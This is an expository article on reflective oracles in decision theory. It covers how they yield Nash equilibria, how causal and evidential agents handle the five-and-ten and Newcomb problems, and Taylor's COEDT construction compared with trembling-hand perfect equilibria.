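1. Independent strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected utility against the others' strategies.
2. Eᵢ compares player i's actions against those same strategies, because it runs the other players' actual programs and every call to the oracle is a fresh, independent draw.
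3. By the result for a single agent, player i takes only the best actions exactly when the oracle meets the reflection conditions for (Eᵢ, 1/2).

Any game with rational payoffs and two actions per player fits this form once we rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. F only has to output the actions the players chose. With any reflective oracle, the players then play a Nash equilibrium. Since reflective oracles exist, so does an equilibrium, which proves Nash's theorem for these games. This proof is fairly similar to Nash's, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem.

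Conversely, given any Nash equilibrium of the game, we can set the oracle's answers to the n queries to s₁, …, sₙ. By the theorem, these answers meet the reflection conditions, and they extend to an oracle that is reflective everywhere. So for every Nash equilibrium, good or bad, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

The encyclopedia illustrates this freedom with a coordination game. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if they choose up and left, or down and right, and nothing otherwise. If Ann chooses up with probability x and Bob chooses left with probability y, Ann's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability y and Bob's with probability x. The consistent pairs are x = y = 1, x = y = 0 and x = y = 1/2. The first two give each player 1, and the third gives each an expected payoff of 1/2. All three come from reflective oracles, and nothing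 in Ann's or Bob's program favours one of them. In reply to a commenter's question, Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle".

With two different reflective oracles, Ann and Bob could fail to coordinate. If Ann's oracle returns 1 for both queries and Bob's returns 0 for both, Ann chooses up, Bob chooses right, and they get nothing.

The theorem also assumes that every agent's model of the world is accurate and contains the other players' actual programs. Wyeth and colleagues object to the usual practice of assuming an equilibrium, because it isn't clear why players would learn to play any particular one. The 2015 theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because the shared oracle and accurate models make the agents' beliefs about each other correct from the start.

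Wyeth and colleagues extend the theorem to games with many rounds. Their procedure takes programs for the game and all the players, and returns a program for each player's best response. The recursion theorem then gives a set of programs that are best responses to one another. MIRI, the institute where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, announced another extension in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*. This extension is a version of the idealized learning agent AIXI that can model agents as powerful as itself.

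The equilibrium in the many-round version is subgame perfect, so players would choose well even in situations that never arise. Suppose the first player can stop the game, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to the second player, who decides whether both get 2 or both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the second player would choose 0, so the first player stops. If each player chooses a plan once, at the start, a reflective oracle can produce this equilibrium. The second player never gets to move, so both of its plans are worth 1, and the oracle may break the tie in favour of 0. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, the second player's program takes the history of the game as input. After a pass, it compares 2 with 0 and chooses 2, so the first player does better by passing.

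### Actions the agent never takes

The causal agent never divides by the probability of its own action. It values an action by running W_A with that action as input, which gives a result even if the agent is certain to do something else. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the 10 dollar bill, with utility 1, and action 0 be taking the 5 dollar bill, with utility 0.5. The comparison machine outputs 1 with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent takes the 10 dollar bill. Taking the 5 dollar bill still has value 0.5, even though the agent never takes it.

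In *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor explains why a causal agent avoids this circularity. Each simulated world contains a running copy of the agent, but the simulation replaces the copy's output with the imposed action. If nothing else in the world depends on the copy, the simulation can ignore it. So a causal agent that faces no predictors or other agents doesn't need a reflective oracle to avoid the circularity.

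Taylor also points out a difficulty with imposed actions. In a deterministic world where the agent always takes the 10 dollar bill, it could take the 5 dollar bill only if a physical law failed, and that failure could have other important consequences.

The agent also needs the right W_A, and requiring W_A to agree with W about the action taken does not ensure that it has one. Suppose W_A correctly assigns a utility of 0.5 to taking the 5 dollar bill but wrongly assigns 0 to taking the 10 dollar bill. The agent then takes the 5 dollar bill, and W_A still agrees with W about the action taken. The agent avoids undefined values because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it already has a correct model of what each action would cause.

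### Correlation with other agents

When the agent imposes an action on its simulated world, it leaves the other agents' programs unchanged, even if they are exact copies of its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, defecting is worth 1/3 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. If action 1 is defection, the comparison machine therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so the oracle has to answer 1. Two copies of the agent send the same query, get the same answer and both defect, whichever reflective oracle they share. Fallenstein confirmed in 2014 that these agents defect, and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature."

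The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor sends the agent's own query to the oracle and fills the opaque box only if the answer is 0, which means taking one box. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box is full. If $1,001,000 has utility 1, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability about 0.5005. This is only slightly above 1/2, but the oracle must still answer 1 with certainty. The agent therefore takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

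In both problems, the agent ignores that one answer from the oracle determines both its own choice and the other party's. This shared dependence differs from correlation between random choices, which cannot arise here because separate calls to the oracle are independent. According to *mirix stanford report*, the notes of a May 2015 workshop in which Taylor took part, this independence is why causal and evidential estimates agree in a Nash equilibrium.

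The workshop also considered oracles whose random answers can be correlated. With such an oracle, the same causal agents account for correlation among the other players' choices but still ignore any correlation with their own. In Matching Pennies, the oracle could make both players choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half. The second player would lose every round, but would value each action at 1/2 and so see no reason to change.

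## What goes wrong when an evidential agent uses an ordinary reflective oracle?

An evidential agent takes into account what its choice reveals about copies and predictors, which the causal agent ignores. It does this by conditioning on the action, which means considering only the possible histories in which it takes that action. An action the agent never takes has no such histories, so the agent can predict itself correctly and still take a 5 dollar bill when a 10 dollar bill is lying next to it.

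### Conditioning by repeated simulation

Let W again be a machine that simulates the whole world, including the agent's own program A. The causal agent needed a second machine that replaced A's output. The evidential agent can estimate the utility of an action a from W alone, with a machine Cₐ that works as follows:

1. Run W from the start and let A choose for itself.
2. If A took a, find the utility u of the outcome, output 1 with probability u and 0 otherwise, and stop.
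3. If A took another action, discard the run and return to step 1.

Let P(a) be the probability that A takes a, and V the average utility of the runs in which it does. Each run outputs 1 with probability P(a) · V and leads to a fresh start with probability 1 − P(a). If P(a) is above zero, the total probability that Cₐ outputs 1 is

P(a) · V · [1 + (1 − P(a)) + (1 − P(a))² + …] = P(a) · V / P(a) = V,

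which is the expected utility conditional on a. Cₐ needs 1/P(a) runs on average. This could be billions, but a reflective oracle is right about any machine that eventually stops, however long it takes.

If P(a) is zero, the formula gives 0/0 and Cₐ restarts forever. The oracle still has to answer queries about Cₐ. Since Cₐ never outputs 0 or 1, its completed probability can be any number from 0 to 1 under the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026).

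A cannot run these machines, because W contains A, so each run would start another without end. Like the causal agent, A instead queries the oracle about a comparison machine E, but E now uses the machines Cₐ rather than simulations with imposed actions. The causal agent never depends on the oracle's completion, because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that its simulations always stop.

### Two correct predictions

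In the five-and-ten problem, let the $10 bill have utility 1 and the $5 bill utility 1/2. E flips a fair coin. On heads it runs C₁₀ and outputs the result, and on tails it runs C₅ and outputs the opposite. A sends the oracle the query (E, 1/2) and takes the ten if the oracle returns 1 and the five if it returns 0. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1 and A therefore takes the ten.

| q | E outputs 1 | E outputs 0 | E never stops | Permitted answers |
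|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly between 0 and 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | Only 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |

Suppose first that A sometimes takes each bill, so q is strictly between 0 and 1. Then C₁₀ and C₅ both stop. C₁₀ always outputs 1 and C₅ outputs 1 half the time, so E outputs 1 with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 3/4. The oracle must therefore always answer 1, which makes q equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption.

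If q = 1, C₅ never stops. E outputs 1 on heads and runs forever on tails. Neither output has a probability above 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer. If it always answers 1, A always takes the ten.

If q = 0, C₁₀ never stops. E runs forever on heads and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability on tails. Again, the oracle may give any answer. If it always answers 0, A always takes the five, as we assumed. Since E's only oracle queries are about E itself, this answer extends to an oracle that is reflective everywhere.

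The agent therefore correctly predicts that it will always take the five, even though doing so is a bad decision. It is also right that the five is worth 1/2. It is wrong about the value of the ten, and it never corrects this mistake because it never takes the ten.

We can see what the agent believes about the ten by having E use Eisenstat's procedure to draw its answer from the oracle's completion of C₁₀ instead of running C₁₀. If the completed probability is v, E outputs 1 with probability ½v + ¼ when q = 0, which is below 1/2 exactly when v is. The agent leaves the ten because the oracle has assigned it a lower value than the five. At v = 1/2 the two are tied, and the oracle may still choose the five.

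Wyeth and colleagues point out that two machines with the same output probabilities may have different completions. So two evidential agents whose programs differ only in an irrelevant detail can use the same oracle, face the same two bills and take different ones.

The sums of money don't matter much either. An agent offered a choice between nothing and a million dollars can always take nothing and still be consistent, because the oracle may give the million a completed value of zero. In problems where the outcome depends only on the agent's own action, requiring an equilibrium between beliefs and policy rules out random choices between unequal payoffs, but it allows the agent to always take any one action, however bad.

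### A very fragile equilibrium

The difficulty came up in an exchange about evidential and causal decision theory. Christiano (2018) argued for the evidential theory in *EDT vs CDT*. Taylor replied that the post had left out an argument for the causal theory, and quotes the reply in *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Suppose an agent lives in a deterministic universe, knows its own source code and is certain that it will take the five. Conditioning on taking the ten then gives "complete garbage", which may lead the agent to take the five and so make its prediction accurate. In *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible*, Christiano (2018) acknowledged that the first post had omitted an important argument.

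Taylor's reply also considered using a reflective oracle to choose a fixed point. Taylor suspected, but had not checked, that the natural way of asking conditional questions would return arbitrary results for events of probability zero. There would then be one fixed point for each bill, and in each the agent would expect something bad from taking the other bill. The calculation with E confirms that both fixed points exist, though the agent that takes the ten need not expect anything bad from taking the five, because no completed value for the five can exceed 1.

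Taylor then noticed that any chance of taking the ten destroys the bad equilibrium, because the agent's estimate for the ten can be anything only when q = 0 and is exactly right for every q above 0. Suppose q is one in a million. C₁₀ then needs a million runs on average, but it eventually stops and always outputs 1. E outputs 1 with probability 3/4, so the oracle has to recommend the ten with certainty.

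Some bad equilibria are less fragile than this one. In the game from Bell and colleagues, where the agent and a partner draw from the same policy, both could be stuck on b although both would get twice as much by choosing a. If the probability of a rises from 0 to 1 percent, a is worth 0.02 and b is worth 0.99, so b is still better. That agent is right about what would happen if it alone tried a. The agent that takes the five relies on an arbitrary number from the oracle, so there is some hope of excluding its equilibrium without excluding all the others. Taylor's own proposal, COEDT, uses this difference.

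Before COEDT, Taylor knew of three ways to solve the five-and-ten problem. Each relies on a different kind of counterfactual, an account of what would happen if the agent took an action it does not take.

### Imposing the action

The simplest remedy is to use causal counterfactuals, the causal agent's method of imposing each action. In a reply to Christiano, Taylor counts it as an advantage of CDT that taking either bill then always has a defined value, even though an imposed action may break a physical law.

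Suppose the $5 comes with a ticket that pays $100 if a law of nature is ever broken. The agent is sure that the laws are deterministic and never broken, so it is sure that the ticket is worthless. It also expects to take the $10. If it reasons that taking the $5 would have required a break in the laws, it will value the $5 and the ticket together at $105.

This reasoning follows the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals. According to *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, that account implies that, in a deterministic world, a different choice would have meant different laws of nature. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has used deterministic laws to argue against CDT. The paper instead attributes the problem he raises to the account of counterfactuals and offers two repairs: adding impossible worlds to the account, or describing the decision with rigid designators, which are terms that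 refer to the same thing in every possible world.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment takes Ahmed's cases to support EDT and Newcomb's problem to support CDT. Kment proposes judging an action by what happens in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything the decision does not affect is as it actually is. The agent must assume that such worlds exist. This doesn't help an agent that is certain of its own deterministic program, because it would have to assume something it gives probability zero.

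In the plain five-and-ten problem, though, the payoffs don't depend on whether a law was broken, so the causal agent values the five correctly and keeps its advantage despite the objection. The objection does show that a defined value can still be wrong in worlds that contain something like the ticket.

### Proving what would follow

The five-and-ten problem arose for agents that reason by formal proof, before there was a version with oracles. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version, where an agent supposes that it will choose $5, recalls that it always chooses the larger sum, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10.

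Demski and Garrabrant give a precise version. Their agent searches for a proof that taking the five yields x and taking the ten yields y, for some x greater than y. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The agent ends up with the five as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it and takes the five.
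2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent does get 5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the ten, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S.
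5. So S is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five.

More thinking doesn't help, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof in the first place.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that the trouble comes from comparing actions. An agent that only wants at least $7 can act on a proof that its action will bring that much, without knowing what the other action would bring. But an agent that wants the most money has to compare the actions, and so does one that keeps to a default action until it can prove that another is better. If the default is to take the $10, a proof that doing so would yield only $1 can lead this second agent to take the $5 instead, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

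One remedy, which Fallenstein credits to Vladimir Slepnev, is called playing chicken. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Suppose the system could prove that taking the ten yields 0. It can also prove, from the program for the world, that taking the ten yields 10, so it could prove that the agent does not take the ten. If the agent found that proof, it would take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves nothing false, so it cannot prove that taking the ten yields 0.

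The agent now takes the ten, but its proof system cannot prove that it won't take the five. The agent therefore does take the five in some models of the axioms, which are mathematical structures where all the axioms hold. Taylor's second kind of counterfactual consists of such models. It appears in modal UDT, a provability-logic version of updateless decision theory, which recommends the plan that would have looked best in advance. Taylor notes in a comment that the agent may take a given action only in models where Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent, which would make these models an odd guide to the value of taking the five.

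A commenter on Taylor's post, who had proof-based agents in mind, proposed a similar rule in which the agent takes the ten whenever its world model assigns probability zero to taking it. Taylor answered that, with world models like a reflective oracle, asking whether a probability is exactly zero can lead to liar paradoxes. With a reflective oracle, the rule simply fails to remove the bad equilibrium. Let Q be a machine that runs A and outputs 1 if A takes the ten. A first sends the query (Q, 0), takes the ten if the answer is 0, and otherwise follows the oracle's answer about E. If A never takes the ten, Q outputs 1 with probability exactly 0, which is the threshold, so the oracle may answer 1. A then queries the oracle about E, gets 0 and takes the five.

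### Taking every action now and then

The remaining remedy is exploration, which is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Suppose A picks a bill at random 2 percent of the time and otherwise follows the oracle. Each bill then has a probability of at least 1 percent, so both C machines stop and the oracle has to recommend the ten. A still takes the five 1 percent of the time, which costs little here but could be disastrous if the worse action were driving off a bridge.

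An agent can be uncertain about what it will do and still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would also behave insanely. Suppose the left path is worth 0.5, the right path is worth 1 to a healthy agent but only 0.1 to a damaged one, and the probability of damage is one in a million. If a healthy agent never goes right, the expected utility conditional on going right is 0.1. This expectation is well defined because the agent sometimes goes right, so a reflective oracle has to recommend the left path. The right path would look better only if a healthy agent took it with a probability of more than about 0.8 in a million. Accidental noise can therefore make a bad equilibrium more robust, because it replaces an arbitrary estimate of the right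 path's value with an accurate one based only on cases where the agent is damaged.

Something similar may happen to an agent that learns to predict itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an evidential agent that predicts using reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, which covers all machines that use the same reflective oracle. This predictor gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. According to Wyeth, it is an open problem what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to zero.

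An agent can explore without being explicitly told to act at random. Taylor also counts the optimism of asymptotic decision theory, a proposal for agents that learn from many similar problems, as exploration. To see why optimism can amount to exploration, suppose that after each discarded run, the machine Cₐ stops with probability 1/100 and outputs 1, as if the action had the best possible utility. Suppose also that the ten is now worth 0.8 and the five 0.5. An agent that never took one of the two would value it at 1 and switch to it. In the only equilibrium, the agent takes the five about two-thirds of 1 percent of the time, just often enough to bring its estimate for the five down to 0.8.

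Deliberate exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. They suggest that whenever the agent is too sure which action it will take, it should take a different one.

Unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent about what would happen if it took an action as a regular policy. An example from the literature is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would not steal. The interviewer may fail to predict a theft that happens only as rare random exploration, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable when the applicant tries it. An applicant that stole as a regular policy would not get the job. This is a serious flaw for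 an evidential agent in particular, because it conditions on its actions for the information they carry about what others have predicted, and a random action that nobody could foresee carries none.

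## Does excluding unstable equilibria solve the problem?

Exploration gives the agent a correct estimate of the ten, but makes it sometimes take the five. In *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor proposes COEDT, a form of evidential decision theory with a new kind of oracle, which estimates the ten correctly and always takes it. Its definition excludes an equilibrium if even the slightest chance of another action would always destroy it. In some other problems, however, COEDT can still settle on a poor equilibrium.

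### An oracle for conditional questions

The construction starts from a finite set of probabilistic oracle machines. Each machine must always stop and output 0 or 1, and it may query the oracle only about machines in the set. A query is a list of four machines (m₁, n₁, m₂, n₂). It asks which of two conditional probabilities is larger:

- P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1), the probability that m₁ outputs 1 given that n₁ does, or
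- P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1), the same for m₂ and n₂.

The answer 1 means that the upper one is larger, and the answer 0 means that the lower one is.

A conditional oracle is a table with a fixed answer, 0 or 1, for every query. A conditional oracle distribution, or COD, gives each possible table a probability. To run machines with a COD, we draw one table from the COD and let every machine use that table. The probabilities in a query are over this draw and the machines' own coin flips.

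Repeated calls to an ordinary reflective oracle are independent, but here every machine that sends the same query in the same run gets the same answer.

An evidential agent needs the shared table. Let A be the agent's program and U a machine that simulates the world, including a copy of A, and outputs 1 with a probability equal to the utility of the outcome. The agent's decision depends on the probability that U outputs 1 given that A outputs 1. If A and its copy could receive different answers, the copy might take the five while A outputs "ten". A's output would then give no information about what happened inside U.

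Let N be a machine that runs A and outputs the opposite, so that N outputs 1 exactly when A chooses action 0. For a choice between two actions, the whole program of A is:

1. Send the query (U, A, U, N).
2. Take the action given by the answer.

The agent therefore follows the evidential rule, taking action 1 if U is more likely to output 1 given action 1 than given action 0. The conditional oracle compares these conditional probabilities directly, so the agent doesn't need to run simulations that might restart forever.

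In the five-and-ten problem, action 1 is again taking the ten, and the utilities are still 1 and 1/2. (Taylor gives the five a utility of 0, which doesn't change the argument.) U runs A, then outputs 1 if A takes the ten and a fair coin flip if A takes the five. The set contains three machines, U, A and N, so there are 3⁴ = 81 queries and 2⁸¹ possible tables. Only the answer to (U, A, U, N) affects what the machines do.

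### Comparing without dividing

A COD has to be correct about machines that use it. As with ordinary reflective oracles, we can take a candidate Q, work out which candidates would answer correctly about machines that use Q, and look for a Q that is one of them.

Taylor's basic rule for corrections avoids division. Q *weakly leads to* Q′ if the following holds for every query (m₁, n₁, m₂, n₂). Compute the two products

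- L = P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) · P(n₂ = 1)
- R = P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) · P(n₁ = 1)

with the table drawn from Q. If L is greater than R, Q′ must answer 1 for certain. If L is less than R, Q′ must answer 0 for certain. If they are equal, Q′ may give either answer or randomize.

When both conditions have positive probability, dividing L and R by P(n₁ = 1) · P(n₂ = 1) gives the two conditional probabilities, so the rule compares them as intended. If P(n₁ = 1) is zero, L is zero because n₁ and m₁ never output 1 together, and R is zero because P(n₁ = 1) is one of its factors. L and R are then equal whatever the other machines do, so the rule permits any answer. The same happens if P(n₂ = 1) is zero.

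In the five-and-ten problem, let ε be the probability that Q answers 1 to the agent's query, which is also the probability that A takes the ten. Then L = ε(1 − ε) and R = ½ε(1 − ε).

| ε | L | R | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00495 | Only 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.00495 | Only 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

A COD with ε = 0 can therefore weakly lead to itself, which again allows an agent that always takes the five. Replacing division with multiplication only turns the undefined 0/0 into 0 = 0, which is always true.

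### Borrowing answers from nearby distributions

In the table, the rule permits both answers at ε = 0 but only the answer 1 at every ε just above 0. Taylor's remedy is to extend the answer from these nearby distributions to the one at ε = 0. The construction has four steps.

A COD is fully mixed if it gives every table positive probability. Some tables answer 1 to the agent's query and others answer 0, so under a fully mixed COD the agent takes each action with positive probability. We start with all pairs (Q, Q′) in which Q is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q′. In these pairs, the answers about both actions are meaningful.

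In the five-and-ten problem, no fully mixed COD can be its own correction, because every correction of a fully mixed COD answers 1 for certain and so is not fully mixed.

Suppose that fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … converge to Q, that each Qₖ weakly leads to some Q′ₖ, and that Q′₁, Q′₂, Q′₃, … converge to Q′. Then Q′ also counts as a correction of Q. This amounts to taking the closure of the relation's graph, and it defines corrections for distributions in which the agent is certain of its action.

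If Q has several corrections, any mixture of them counts as a correction too. This step, called taking the convex hull, is needed to apply Kakutani's theorem.

Q *leads to* Q′ if Q′ is one of the corrections these steps produce. A COD is reflective if it is a fixed point, meaning that it leads to itself.

Taylor was unsure whether the mixtures add anything, since the corrections might always form a convex set without them. Here is an example where they don't. Let n output the oracle's answer to one query and m its answer to another, and let Q always answer 0 to n's query. P(m = 1 | n = 1) is then undefined under Q, but fully mixed distributions close to Q can give it any value. Suppose two more queries compare this probability with 1/3 and 2/3. Both answers must be 0 if we approach Q through distributions where the probability is 0.1, and both must be 1 if it is 0.9. An equal mixture of these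 two corrections answers each query at random. No single sequence can produce this, because the probability would have to equal both 1/3 and 2/3.

The repair does not change well-defined answers. Taylor proves that a fully mixed COD has exactly the same corrections as before, and that if Q leads to Q′, it also weakly leads to Q′. So the new rule can only remove corrections. A reflective COD must still answer a query correctly whenever both of its conditions have positive probability and the two conditional probabilities differ.

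### Why a reflective distribution exists

There are finitely many tables, so a COD is a finite list of probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is convex and compact, so Kakutani's theorem is enough, without Ky Fan's extension to infinitely many dimensions. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point if each COD's set of corrections is non-empty and convex, and the map from CODs to their sets of corrections has a closed graph.

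**Every Q has at least one correction.** Let Qₖ = (1 − 1/k) · Q + (1/k) · R, where R is a fully mixed distribution. Each Qₖ is fully mixed, and the sequence converges to Q. Each Qₖ has a correction, because the rule imposes at most one requirement on each query and we can choose the answers to different queries independently. These corrections may not converge as k grows, but some subsequence does, by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, and its limit is a correction of Q.

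**Convex.** The step that adds the mixtures ensures this.

**Closed graph.** Adding the limits makes the graph closed, and it stays closed when we add the mixtures. By Carathéodory's theorem, any mixture of points from a set in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 of them. So if a sequence of mixtures converges, we can pass to a subsequence in which the d + 1 points and their weights also converge. The limits of the points are corrections, because the graph was closed before we added the mixtures. The limit of the mixtures is a mixture of these corrections, so it belongs to the graph.

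A reflective COD therefore exists for every finite set of machines that always halt and make queries only about one another. An ordinary reflective oracle, by contrast, covers infinitely many machines, including those that never halt. Taylor left open whether reflective CODs exist for infinite sets.

### Why COEDT takes the ten

The proof follows the construction:

1. Let Q be any fully mixed COD. The agent takes the ten with a probability ε strictly between 0 and 1. Then ε(1 − ε) is greater than ½ε(1 − ε), so every correction of Q answers 1 to the agent's query for certain.
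2. If a sequence of distributions all answer 1 for certain, so does its limit.
3. If several distributions all answer 1 for certain, so does any mixture of them.
4. Every COD, fully mixed or not, therefore leads only to distributions that answer 1 for certain. A reflective COD leads to itself, so it answers 1 for certain, and the agent takes the ten.

The COD in which the agent always takes the five leads only to distributions in which the agent takes the ten. This COD is therefore no longer one of its own corrections, so it is no longer an equilibrium.

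The agent also has a correct estimate for the bill it never takes. We can check this by adding a machine C that outputs 1 with probability c and a machine T that always outputs 1. The query (U, N, C, T) compares the value of the five with c. The five is worth exactly 1/2 under every fully mixed COD, so a reflective COD must answer 1 if c is below 1/2 and 0 if c is above it. With an ordinary reflective oracle, the value of the bill never taken was an arbitrary completion.

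The proof extends beyond dollar bills to any problem where one action has the higher conditional value under every fully mixed COD, so COEDT always chooses a million dollars over nothing. This includes Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs A. The predictor and the agent then use the same table, so the prediction is always right. With $1,001,000 as utility 1, taking one box is worth about 0.999 and taking both is worth about 0.001 under every fully mixed COD. COEDT therefore takes one box, whereas the causal agent with a shared reflective oracle took both.

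Taylor considered COEDT "major progress in decision theory" and counted it as a new way to solve the five-and-ten problem. It is closest to exploration among the earlier solutions, since both evaluate an action using cases where the agent takes it with a tiny probability. In COEDT, however, these cases occur only in the sequence that defines the equilibrium, and the agent itself never takes the five. The drawback is that the oracle is slightly wrong in those cases. Taylor notes that to the extent COEDT has counterfactuals, they are worlds where the oracle distribution is very close to the real one but is not reflective.

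### Trembling hands

Taylor compares COEDT with trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). Selten wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on unreasonable behavior in parts of a game that the players never reach.

In the earlier game, the first player stops, which gives both players 1, because the second player plans to respond to a pass by giving both 0 rather than 2. If the first player passes by mistake even once in a million games, the second player does better by planning to give both 2.

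Selten's definition uses a sequence of such mistakes. A fully mixed strategy, like a fully mixed COD, gives every action a positive probability. In a game where each player chooses once, a set of strategies s is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of sets of fully mixed strategies converges to s, and each player's strategy in s is a best reply to the other players' strategies at every point in the sequence. The mistakes disappear in the limit. The equilibrium with the plan to choose 0 is not trembling-hand perfect.

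The result depends on which mistakes the sequence contains. An example adapted from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) shows why Selten restricted them. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player 2. If player 1 continues, both players choose at the same time, with these payoffs to player 1 and player 2:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

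If player 1 continues, top is better for them than bottom whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore choose left, and player 1 should continue and get 3. But suppose we treat player 1 as choosing a complete plan at the start: stop, continue with top, or continue with bottom. Then there is another trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 stops because player 2 would choose right. To show that it is perfect, we only need a sequence in which player 1 mistakenly continues with bottom more often than with top. When player 1 continues, right then gives player 2 more than 1 on average, while left gives exactly 1.

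Selten responded by treating each decision as if a separate agent made it, where each agent shares the player's goals but makes mistakes independently. He called this the agent normal form. If player 1 continues by mistake, the agent that makes the next decision still intends to choose top and almost always does. Player 2 then prefers left, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium in this sense, as long as no player forgets what they knew or did earlier.

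COEDT places no such restriction on mistakes. A fully mixed COD can give the tables any positive probabilities, so a wrong answer to one query may nearly always come with a wrong answer to another. The agent's own mistakes matter most in COEDT, because an evidential agent has to condition on its own actions.

Participants at the May 2015 workshop at Stanford combined Selten's idea with reflective oracles three years before COEDT. *mirix stanford report* defines a trembling hand reflective oracle as a limit of oracles that are reflective for slightly noisy programs, as the noise goes to zero. The participants did not apply it to the five-and-ten problem, but it would have worked there. Suppose that, with probability η, each call returns a fair coin flip instead of the oracle's answer. The evidential agent of the previous section then takes each bill with probability at least η/2, so the oracle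 has to recommend the ten, as it does with deliberate exploration. As η goes to zero, the probability that the agent takes the ten goes to 1, and the completed value of the five stays at 1/2.

The two proposals differ in Newcomb's problem. In the noisy version of an ordinary reflective oracle, the predictor and the agent call the oracle separately, with separate noise. Taking one box by mistake is then no more informative about the prediction than unpredictable exploration, so the evidential agent takes both boxes. In COEDT, the predictor shares the agent's table and so foresees even the agent's mistakes, which is why COEDT can value a rare action for the evidence it provides.

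### How unstable is too unstable?

Taylor describes COEDT as looking for a "not-extremely-unstable equilibrium". This is a much weaker demand than stability in dynamical systems, where the system must stay close to the equilibrium from every starting point that is close enough. For CODs, we could change an equilibrium slightly, correct the result repeatedly, and see where this leads. Roughly, COEDT requires only that at least one sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches the equilibrium and that its corrections approach it too. (A mixture of the limits of several such sequences of corrections will also do.) The agent that always takes the five fails even this, because every fully mixed COD, however close, has corrections that take the ten.

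An example with a forecast shows the difference. The agent can take a $5 bill or lift a cover. Before it chooses, a machine asks the oracle whether the agent lifts the cover with probability above 1/2, and puts $10 under the cover if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, there is nothing there. In the notation above, the machine's query is (A, T, C, T), where C is a fair coin. With utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 for $10, $5 and nothing, there are three equilibria to compare:

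| Agent lifts the cover | Forecast | Expected utility | After a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | 1 | Corrections lead back |
| Half the time | Yes in half the cases where the agent lifts | 1/2 | Corrections usually lead away |
| Never | No | 1/2 | Depends on the change |

All three come from reflective CODs, so COEDT permits each of them.

The agent that always lifts the cover is in a stable equilibrium. After any small change, the forecast is still very likely to be yes when the agent lifts the cover, so lifting remains better than taking the $5.

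The agent that lifts half the time is in a dynamically unstable equilibrium. If the probability of lifting rises to 0.51, the corrected forecast is always yes. Lifting is then worth 1, and the next correction makes the agent lift every time. If the probability falls to 0.49, the forecast is always no and the agent ends up never lifting. But COEDT permits this equilibrium because we can choose a sequence in which the oracle makes mistakes only on other queries. Throughout that sequence, lifting stays exactly as good as the $5 and its probability stays at exactly 1/2, so the oracle's answers to both relevant queries remain unconstrained.

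For the agent that never lifts the cover, the result depends on how the oracle's mistakes are correlated. The value of lifting is the probability that the forecast is yes given that the agent lifts. If mistakes about the agent's query and the forecast are independent, the forecast is almost certainly no when the agent lifts by mistake, so lifting is worth almost nothing and the agent keeps taking the $5. If the two mistakes nearly always occur together, the forecast is almost certainly yes when the agent lifts, and the correction makes it lift every time. COEDT permits the equilibrium in which the agent never lifts because independent mistakes are enough to support it.

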